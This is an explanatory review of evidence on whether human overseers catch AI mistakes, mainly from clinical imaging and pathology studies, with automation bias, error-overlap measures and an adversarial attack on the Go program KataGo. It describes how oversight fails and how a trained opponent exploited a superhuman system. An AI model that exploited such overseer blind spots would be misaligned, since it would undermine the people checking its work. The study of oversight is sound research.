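# Can human overseers catch the mistakes of AI systems that reason differently from them? The clinical evidence and what it implies

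## What catching a machine's mistake requires

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people, called overseers, check what an AI system produces and correct its mistakes before they do harm. Every oversight scheme, whether technical or legal, assumes that overseers will notice when the system is wrong. Medical researchers have had good opportunities to test this assumption, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis can often show who was right. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 140 empirical studies of clinicians working with AI between 2015 and October 2025, and 86 of them compared people's results with and without it.

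### The steps of catching an error

A radiologist is reading a screening mammogram, a set of breast X-rays from a woman who most likely has no disease. Computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious spots on medical images for a clinician to inspect, has already scored the images from 0 to 100. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this arrangement in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Their commercial program put a coloured mark on any spot that scored 10 or more, and they counted a top score of 40 or more as a positive AI reading. Suppose the woman has a small tumour but the top score is 8, so the images carry no mark.

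To catch that error, the radiologist has to look at the part of the breast where the tumour is, judge it suspicious, notice that this judgement conflicts with the low score, decide that the software is wrong, and send the woman for more tests. If any of these steps fails, she gets a letter telling her she is healthy, so the outcome alone does not show which step failed.

Eye tracking gives some idea of how often radiologists miss an abnormality because they don't look at it, or look too briefly. In *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) tracked the gaze of 17 radiologists as they searched 80 mammograms for masses without AI. The radiologists never looked at about a quarter of the masses they missed, and they looked at another quarter for less than half a second. They looked at the remaining half for longer but still did not report them, so those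 errors occurred after the radiologists had looked at the masses.

Whether someone notices a conflict is harder to observe, and the neatest attempt comes from outside medicine. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with a program that diagnosed faults. At the end of the session the program gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as each student accepted or rejected it, the experimenters froze the simulation and asked what the student had checked and seen. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed, four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed, and one had noticed the contradiction and followed the program anyway. Eleven people are too few to estimate the proportions reliably, but the group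 of four matters for oversight because a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check.

An overseer's decision about who is right depends heavily on how firm their own view is. In the mammography study, the radiologists read every exam first without AI and then, six weeks later, with the AI's score on the screen. On the second reading they withdrew 168 of their individual flags and added only six. All but seven of the withdrawn flags were on exams they had rated 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion, the rating for a finding that could go either way. Most of the withdrawals were correct, since 111 concerned healthy women, but the other 57 concerned women with cancer. Some of these reversals would probably have happened without AI, because radiologists who reread doubtful images after six weeks do not always reach the same judgment.

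People do not always act on a correct decision. In Swedish screening, two readers assess each exam, and two radiologists discuss any exam that either reader flags and decide whether to recall the patient. When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues ran this procedure without AI, at least one reader flagged 318 of the 379 cancers, but after discussion the radiologists recalled only 307, missing eleven that a reader had flagged.

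### Catch rate and wrongful override

Two quantities describe how well an overseer does this job. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the human reviewer detects and corrects. A wrongful override occurs when the reviewer replaces a correct AI answer with a wrong one. An overseer who rejected everything would have a high catch rate but be useless, so the two figures need to be considered together.

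If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the reviewer's catch rate is *c*, and the reviewer wrongly overrides a share *w* of the AI's correct answers, then the accuracy of the final result is

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who catches 20 of its 100 errors and never wrongly overrides it raises the total to 920. Another reviewer who catches 80 of the errors but changes 60 correct answers to wrong ones also ends at 920. Their final accuracy is the same, but which of them is on duty matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the reviewer to stop the AI's mistakes.

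Knowing how accurate the AI and the reviewer each are alone isn't enough to tell how many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer will catch. If the AI errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, a clinician who errs in 150 of the same cases might be wrong on all 100 that the AI gets wrong, or on none of them. The clinician may also behave differently after seeing the AI's answer.

Average accuracy can also mislead in medicine when few patients have the disease. Wolfe and colleagues put the share of screened women who have breast cancer at roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, so a reader who cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time. Researchers therefore report both sensitivity, the share of diseased cases a reader identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy cases the reader clears. In the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, sensitivity fell from 81% without AI to 75% with it, while specificity rose from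 67% to 86%. Overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, but with AI the team missed 39 cancers it had found unaided and found 16 it had missed without it.

The catch rate can't be calculated from sensitivity and specificity alone. The program on its own missed 118 of the 379 cancers, and the radiologists using it missed 95. If the program had also missed all 95, the radiologists caught 23 of its 118 misses, or 19%. If it had missed none of the 95, they caught all 118. The actual rate is probably nearer the low end, since radiologists seldom dismiss a cancer that the program has marked, but the published totals are consistent with anything in between. To find the catch rate, researchers have to compare the AI's answer with the human's case by case. Most don't make this their main result. Of the 73 diagnostic studies with a quantifiable outcome that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 39 used accuracy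 as their primary measure, more than used any other.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA from the late 1990s, the psychologist Skitka distinguished two kinds of uncaught error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless shadow. An omission error is missing something because the system did not flag it. The tumour with a score of 8 could lead to an omission error, because the software leaves it unmarked and so gives the overseer no advice to examine.

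### How researchers measure error-catching

The AI's errors are hard to study because they are rare in ordinary practice. Two thousand screening exams contain at most about ten cancers, and a program like the one in the Swedish study would miss around three of them. Researchers therefore use enriched test sets, which contain far more disease or AI errors than ordinary practice does.

Enriching a test set with cancer cases can change how radiologists read it. Half of the women in the Swedish study had cancer. Without AI, the study's readers had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67%. Other radiologists, who had read the same mammograms years earlier in routine screening, had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually sensed how common cancer was in the set and lowered their threshold. The original readers also had the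 women's biopsy histories, which may account for part of the gap. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes Wolfe as saying that readers miss more as disease becomes rarer. A catch rate from an enriched set is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a clinic, though a comparison between two conditions on the same set is more reliable.

The usual design has the same readers interpret the same cases with and without AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies Strong and colleagues counted that compared people with and without AI, 42 had several readers or within-reader comparisons. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the British breast screening programme read the same cases without AI first and with it six weeks later, and tracked their eyes. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI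 was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. The eye tracking shows where the readers looked, and the unaided reading shows what each could judge alone. If a reader finds a tumour unaided and misses it when the software leaves it unmarked, lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. The weak point is the fixed order, because readers may be more tired of the task or more familiar with the images the second time.

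To study how people decide who is right, experimenters plant the errors themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that an AI system had rated a series of mammograms. The first ten ratings were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Because researchers using this design know which advice is wrong, they can directly count both commission errors and wrongful overrides. A randomized trial adds a comparison group. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases with advice from a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and answers in fluent prose. The trial randomly assigned each physician to receive either unaltered advice or advice with serious errors inserted in three of the cases, so any difference between the groups beyond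 chance comes from the errors. But no patient was at risk, and advice that is wrong half the time may make people warier than a usually reliable product would.

Researchers use before-and-after comparisons to study what happens when the AI is switched off. Sánchez reviews a Polish study that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The researchers observed only how endoscopists looked and judged, since there was no AI answer to dispute. They could look for signs of skill loss, but a change in the mix of patients over those months could produce the same figures.

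Screening trials come closest to what patients experience. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI. According to Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, the software in the AI arm scored each exam from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read exams scoring 9 or below while two read those scoring 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds in the two arms. This comparison tests the whole process, including the action taken and its consequences, but is much less informative about each step. When a cancer surfaces a year after a low score and a single reading, both the software and the radiologist have failed, but we cannot tell from the trial's headline rates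 whether the radiologist deferred to the software or would have missed the tumour anyway.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's argument

The suspicion that people check machines badly is older than medical AI and comes largely from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Manzey and colleagues trace the term to work by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in 1996. An experiment in Skitka's NASA report shows why the bias worried them. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator and responded to 100 events on their gauges and map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the instruments were always reliable.

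The aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of those on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six others the instruments contradicted the aid's instruction, and students followed the instruction 3.92 times on average. These were undergraduates with a few minutes of practice, and professionals might do better. Sánchez recounts that researchers later documented the same tendency among users of clinical decision software.

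Bainbridge (1983) had already argued in *Ironies of Automation* that supervising a machine is hard even for careful operators. Writing about chemical plants and flight decks, she observed that designers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the operator it replaced to supervise it. But skills decay without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and will have to take over just when something has gone wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

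She drew partly on laboratory studies of attention, which had found that even motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. The rest of her argument is reasoning from how skills work. It applies only partly to radiologists, who still read every image and so keep practising, but it applies more strongly where software takes over part of the reading.

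Bainbridge also argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because it may weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if people brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, that judgement is a doubtful test of its results. Bainbridge called the monitor's job "an impossible task". She proposed making the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that the operator could follow, even at some loss of efficiency. Designers of modern diagnostic AI have mostly not done this.

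Her argument leaves two questions open. The first is whether help from AI changes people's ability to catch errors, either while they are looking at its answer or later, by affecting their own skill. The second is whether it matters that the AI works differently from them. The difference might be useful, because an overseer who gets different cases wrong could catch some of the machine's mistakes. It might also leave the overseer unable to tell whether an unfamiliar answer is right.

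## How AI systems solve tasks differently from people, and where their errors overlap

An AI system can work differently from the person checking it in three ways that matter for oversight. It may use a real signal that people cannot see, rely on a misleading cue that people would reject if they knew about it, or reach a familiar answer by an unfamiliar procedure. One system can do all three, but each creates a different problem for the overseer.

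### Signals people cannot see

Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Neural networks do far better. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks at Google on photographs from 284,335 patients. Given one man's photograph and one woman's, their network ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time. This figure is called the area under the curve, or AUC, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

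To find out what the network used, Poplin and colleagues mapped the image regions that most influenced each prediction. They showed the maps to ophthalmologists who did not know what the network was predicting. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, but they did not show which feature in that area the network was using.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, looked for a cue that people could learn to use to tell men's fundus photographs from women's. Their own network classified 82.9% of photographs correctly. They covered parts of each image to see how the network's score changed, which led them to the blood vessels around the optic disc, where they found that the angle between certain vessels differs between men and women. They then taught this cue in an online quiz, with 50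 practice photographs with feedback and 50 test photographs. The 210 people who finished it, 30 of them ophthalmologists, averaged 54%, and the ophthalmologists did no better than the rest. The best participants scored around 70%. The network was evidently using more than the vessel angle, but nobody has identified what else it used.

Hospitals know their patients' sex, so no one needs to check this prediction. But a diagnostic network could rely on a signal of the same kind. An overseer who examined the image might then be unable to see why the network was right or notice when it was wrong.

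In a more troubling case, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists had generally assumed to be impossible. On chest X-rays from hospitals whose images were not used in training, the networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers tested several possible explanations, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build gave only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows, made little difference. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

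Earlier research had found that chest X-ray models wrongly declared Black patients healthy more often than white patients. If a model's reading of race contributes to such errors, a radiologist reviewing its answers one at a time cannot notice, because radiologists cannot see race in the image. The errors would show up only as a pattern across many patients, so Gichoya and colleagues recommend auditing models' performance by race.

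Researchers can also mistake a correlation particular to one dataset for a hidden signal in the body. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks that learned to predict age and sex from heart ultrasounds and could still do so at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that varied with it among the patients studied. Gichoya's team tested many such characteristics and found none that explained its own result, though it could not exclude a combination of them.

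### Misleading cues people would reject

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt networks of this type to see what they had learned. In the usual training data, the 408 images of infected patients came from scientific publications and websites, while the more than 112,000 images of uninfected patients came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis, whether or not it had anything to do with the lungs. The networks' predictive performance fell by half when the team tested them on X-rays from Spain.

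One of the cues was the small letter that marks the left or right side of an X-ray, which differed in style between the sources. When the researchers replaced the marker on an uninfected patient's image with one from an infected patient's, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame also raised the odds, because infected patients' shoulders tended to sit higher in the training images.

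Any radiologist would dismiss a printed letter as evidence of pneumonia. But the network outputs only a score, which looks the same whether it comes from the letter or the lungs. The radiologist can still read the lungs independently, and doing so should reveal many of the network's errors. This is an advantage over the retinal case, where people have little basis for a judgment of their own.

DeGrave and colleagues found that testing a model at a new hospital, the usual way developers look for such shortcuts, can miss those that work in both places. For instance, the difference in patients' positioning also appeared in the Spanish images, so part of the performance that remained there may also have been spurious. Shortcuts also occur in approved products, not only in hastily built research models. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski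 and colleagues (2022) describe a skin-cancer classifier with European approval as a medical device. It had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks on the skin with melanoma, and its false-positive rate rose by 40% in an outside test.

### Familiar answers by unfamiliar procedures

Quicksort and Mergesort are standard methods for sorting a list. They take different steps but always produce the same list, so nobody could tell from the result which one had run. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use this example to distinguish what a system decides from how it decides. We can prove that the two sorting methods will always agree, but we only know that a trained network has agreed with people on the cases someone has tested.

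Makino and colleagues tested whether radiologists and neural networks read mammograms differently. They blurred 720 screening exams to varying degrees, which removes fine detail but leaves coarse shapes, and gave them to ten radiologists and a set of neural networks. If blurring hurts one reader's performance but not another's, the two must be using different features. For microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium, blurring hurt the performance of both, so the experiment could not show whether they worked differently. For soft-tissue lesions such as masses, it hurt the networks' performance and had almost no effect on the radiologists'.

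Seven radiologists then outlined the most suspicious regions in 120 of the exams. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside the outlines harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring the inside did much less harm. The networks were using fine texture scattered across parts of the breast that the radiologists had not outlined. But this texture wasn't needed to separate malignant from other cases, since networks trained on blurred images did so about as well. The sample contained only about 30 malignant soft-tissue lesions, so the study should be repeated on a larger set.

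Some of the fine texture may be informative rather than misleading. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, did roughly the reverse of Makino's experiment, removing coarse structure and keeping fine detail. At two of their four filter settings, 34 expert radiologists became better at picking out mammograms from women who had no visible lesion but would develop cancer two to three years later. The result is less secure because those two settings were not adjacent. Still, it suggests that fine detail can carry signs of disease, and that radiologists can use some of them when the more obvious features are gone.

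When software flags a patch of tissue that looks ordinary to a radiologist, the radiologist cannot easily tell whether it contains an early sign of cancer or an artefact of the scanner. Language models add another difficulty, since the reasoning they write out may differ from the computation that produced the answer.

### Measuring error overlap

It is hard to observe how two judges reason, but easy to record whether they fail on the same cases. Geirhos and colleagues call their measure of this error consistency and write it as κ, the Greek letter kappa:

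κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both judges are right about a case or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often that would happen if their errors were unrelated. For judges with accuracies *p* and *q*, it is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). κ corrects for expected agreement because accurate judges agree on most cases anyway. According to *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two judges who are each 95% accurate will agree on 90.5% of cases if their errors are unrelated. κ is 0 when the errors overlap as much as chance would produce, positive when they overlap more, and negative when they overlap less.

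Take 1,000 cases, a human who is 80% accurate and an AI that is 90% accurate. The human makes 200 errors and the AI makes 100. Expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The rest depends on how many errors the two share:

| Cases both get wrong | Cases both get right | Observed agreement | κ | AI errors on which the unaided human is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 70% | −0.15 | 100 of 100 |
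| 20 | 720 | 74% | 0 | 80 of 100 |
| 80 | 780 | 86% | 0.46 | 20 of 100 |
| 100 | 800 | 90% | 0.62 | 0 of 100 |

The last column is only a guide to the catch rate, since it describes people who have not seen the AI's answer.

κ has some awkward properties as a measure of oversight. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that as a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its κ with people is bound to approach 0. Suppose the AI in the example improves to 99% and the human also gets all ten of its remaining errors wrong. κ is then only 0.08, which looks like near-independence, though the human cannot correct a single error.

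Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) raise another problem with κ in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It counts two judges as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. This matters for oversight because a doctor who suspects the wrong disease still has a reason to question a program that names a different wrong one, but not a program that makes the same mistake. For these reasons, plain case-by-case counts are more useful than κ alone. According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), current reporting standards for clinical AI do not appear to require them.

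### How far human and AI errors overlap

The first measurements showed little agreement between people and image-recognition networks, but close agreement among the networks themselves. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures in which an object's outline conflicted with its surface texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Agreement (κ) was about 0.07 between people and a standard network, 0.33 between one person and another, and 0.71 between two networks of quite different design.

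Newer networks are somewhat closer to people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and more recent vision models. People also differ considerably among themselves. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ between pairs of human observers averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. These figures come from different sets of images, so they are only loosely comparable. Researchers choose strange images for such tests because people and networks make too few errors on ordinary photographs, where the overlap could be different.

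The overlap looks larger in mammography, where the images are the ones clinicians actually read. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 breast cancer survivors in South Korea who developed a new cancer in the opposite breast. The radiologists' original mammogram readings and a commercial AI program run on its own both found 205 of the new cancers. The AI found 66 that the radiologists missed, the radiologists found 38 that the AI missed, and both missed the other 145. These counts give a κ of about 0.54.

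The radiologists found 53.5% of all the cancers. If their misses had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have found about 98 of the 183 cancers that the AI missed, but they found only 38 (21%). The images may explain part of the shortfall, since some tumours barely show on a mammogram, and doctors used ultrasound, MRI or other means to find the cancers that both had missed. The overlap is still a problem, because a radiologist reading the same mammogram as the AI lacks the same information. The counts cover only women with cancer, so they leave out false alarms, which might overlap less.

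AI and human readers do sometimes miss different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers on which the AI and the original readers had disagreed. Those that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. Because the cases were chosen for disagreement, they cannot show how common such disagreements are, but they suggest that the AI errors people can correct tend to involve smaller cancers.

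*Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty* (Jiang, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how readers treat such cases. The eye-tracking experiment used 60 mammograms that were easy, intermediate or difficult for radiologists, for an AI model or for both. At least 73 radiologists had read each case, and their readings determined its difficulty for people. Twenty readers then interpreted the set. On average, their fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) were shortest on cases that were easy for both radiologists and the AI, and longest on cases that were difficult for both. Fixations were second-shortest on cases that were difficult for the AI but easy for radiologists, and second-longest on cases that were easy for the AI but difficult for radiologists.

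The readers' gaze thus seems to have depended on how difficult a case was for people. That makes sense for someone reading alone, but it means that an overseer won't feel the need for special care in the cases where they could best correct the AI. The experiment did not test whether readers would correct the AI in those cases.

Outside medicine, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared people and a language model on judgements about AI safety and found that their errors partly overlapped. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of items and the model on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored more than ten percentage points higher than either. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies, so adding a person helped more than adding a second model would have. The human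 advantage was relatively large on questions about deceptive alignment, where a system only appears to share its developers' aims. The model more often had the better answer on questions about bias and fairness.

The evidence from forecasting is less encouraging. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tend to err in the same direction, quite strongly on a benchmark of forecasting questions and more modestly on a set of social-science studies. The researchers tried to make the models err differently by prompting them to anticipate human mistakes, argue against the obvious view or use different information, but none of these methods worked reliably.

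Low overlap in errors does not guarantee a useful overseer. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares the judgements of two language models, trained for the task and working together, with those of a panel of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. Both were right on 24 pitches, the AI alone on 32, the experts alone on 13 and neither on 20. Their errors were close to independent (κ is about 0.03). But the experts were right on only 42% of all the pitches and on 13 of the 33 that the AI got wrong (39%), so they made too many mistakes to be much of a safeguard.

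### Why difference both helps and hinders

When an AI system solves a task differently from a person, that person can be more useful as a second judge, but can also find the AI's answers harder to check.

Some direct evidence that reviewers help more when they err differently comes from AI systems that judge other AI systems. Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark the answers of other models. Each marker gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. In a separate experiment, a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two differed more. Goel's team also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, it will become harder to replace a person who errs differently with another AI. These findings don't establish that people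 are also lenient toward reasoning similar to their own, but a reviewer who shares a system's blind spot cannot correct it.

The drawback is clearest in the retinal photographs. Suppose people trained by Dieck's quiz checked the network's answers, and their errors were unrelated to the network's. Out of 1,000 photographs, the network would get 171 wrong, and the people would be right on about 92 of those. They would also disagree with the network on about 381 of the 829 it got right, so the network would be right in about four out of five disagreements. An overseer who overruled the network at every disagreement would correct about 92 errors and introduce about 381. To catch errors without introducing more, overseers would need some way of telling which disagreements to trust. If people could follow the network's reasoning, that would be the obvious way to tell.

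The balance between the two effects therefore depends largely on whether the overseer can judge the case without the AI. A radiologist can look for pneumonia no matter what a COVID-19 classifier relied on, so the classifier's odd method does little to prevent a check. The balance also depends heavily on how clinicians combine their own judgement with the AI's.

The board game Go provides the best demonstration that a very capable system can fail where a person would not. Players take turns placing stones to enclose territory, and they capture enemy stones by surrounding them completely. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won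 more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was running at a setting well above the level of the best human players.

The new program was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger that a human player would have avoided. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often reversed only one move before it lost the stones. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

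The weakness was also hard to remove. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's developers then added ring positions to its training, and the original attacker almost never won. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

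People could recognize KataGo's mistake when they saw it, but that did not mean they knew where to look for it. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and studying its analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. The positions that expose it presumably seldom arise unless someone tries to create them. Even a spectator who saw the ring closing would have had to trust their own reading over that of a program that plays better than any professional and estimated its chance of winning at 99%.

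## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

When a program's answer differs from their own, clinicians must decide which to trust. Several experiments have measured how often they accept a wrong answer from the program. The results range from 0.2% to about 80%, largely because the researchers divided by different totals.

### Planted errors in mammography

The highest figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images, on which higher categories generally mean greater suspicion of cancer. They were also shown ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the last 40 were wrong.

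| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The middle column implies that all three groups also overrode the AI in nearly a fifth of the cases where it was right. The AI was right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms. Combined with the rates in the table, that gives a final accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced, so the first two groups would have done better by copying the AI every time.

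The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice, which presumably helped. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right advice raised it by 20. Some of the wrong ratings may also have been close to correct, since BI-RADS is a graded scale.

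The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category. Their average score on the study's measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for the very experienced ones. In a clinic, following such advice would mostly lead to unnecessary tests, but following the AI when it suggests too low a category could lead radiologists to miss cancers.

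Wrong AI advice may change how radiologists manage a patient even when they categorize the case correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. The estimates had no statistically significant effect on the residents' BI-RADS categories. But in 19.4% of the cases where residents had chosen the right category, they changed the patient's management to fit the AI's error.

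### Real errors in pathology

Experimenters who plant errors in AI advice can choose cases that clinicians would easily get right alone. Real AI programs tend to make mistakes on harder cases, and two pathology experiments from 2026 used real programs.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with a program's estimate on the screen. The program was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for direct DNA sequencing.

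In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), participants whose earlier estimate was on the right side of the threshold followed the program to the wrong side. In another 29, they followed it from the wrong side to the right one. On average, the program still brought estimates closer to the true percentages. In their final estimates, participants gave the program's figure a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier figure 0.55. The program's weight fell to 0.30 when its estimate was further from the truth than theirs, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

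Participants made half of the estimates against a ten-second countdown. Time pressure did not change how often the program misled them, with 19 cases in each condition. But the misled estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 points without it.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller figure. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without PulmoFoundation, an AI model that reads slides of lung tissue. The two readings were four weeks apart, and half of the pathologists used the AI first. Their accuracy was 83.2% without it and 91.7% with it. A pathologist who was right about a case without the AI adopted a wrong answer from it in only 12 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses.

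The AI had few errors for anyone to adopt. It was wrong on 15 cases, which eight pathologists each diagnosed, making 120 assisted diagnoses. The same trial therefore yields very different rates:

| What is counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone but adopted the AI's error, among all assisted diagnoses | 12 of 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Right alone but adopted the AI's error, among diagnoses where the AI was wrong | 12 of 120 | 10% |
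| Right alone but adopted the AI's error, among diagnoses where the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right alone | 12 of 34 | 35% |
| Final diagnosis matched the AI's error, among diagnoses where the AI was wrong | 93 of 120 | 77.5% |

In 81 of the 93 diagnoses behind the 77.5% figure, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so most of that figure reflects overlapping errors rather than deference. Pathologists working alone were right 83% of the time overall, but only 28% of the time (34 of 120) on the cases the AI got wrong.

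With the AI, the pathologists reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120, a catch rate of 22%. This is close to the rate for the less experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, but probably for a different reason. Those radiologists could presumably have rated many of the planted cases correctly on their own, so a warning to be more sceptical might have helped them. It would have done little for the pathologists, who usually did not know the answer.

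The 35% figure comes closest to measuring deference, but it is based on only 34 diagnoses. Some of the 12 pathologists' answers might have differed between readings even without the AI. Also, the pathologists who used the AI first had no earlier diagnosis to abandon.

A short formula explains how the same tendency to defer can produce such different headline figures. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the clinician alone would be right on a share *h* of the AI's errors, and the clinician gives up a share *d* of those right answers. The share of all cases that turn from right to wrong is then

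(1 − *a*) × *h* × *d*.

For PulmoFoundation, this is 0.023 × 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.2%. If an AI were wrong in 30% of cases, and its errors fell on cases that clinicians get right 80% of the time, the same value of *d* would give 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.35, or about 8%. The harm would be nearly 40 times as common even though the pathologists were no more likely to defer.

The 7% in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is also a share of all assisted estimates, including many where the program could not have misled the participant because it was right or the participant was already wrong. The rate must have been higher among the remaining estimates.

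### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Nobody in these experiments learned during the task whether they had been right. In practice, clinicians may discover that a system is unreliable by seeing what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 self-reported physicians recruited through the survey platform Prolific.

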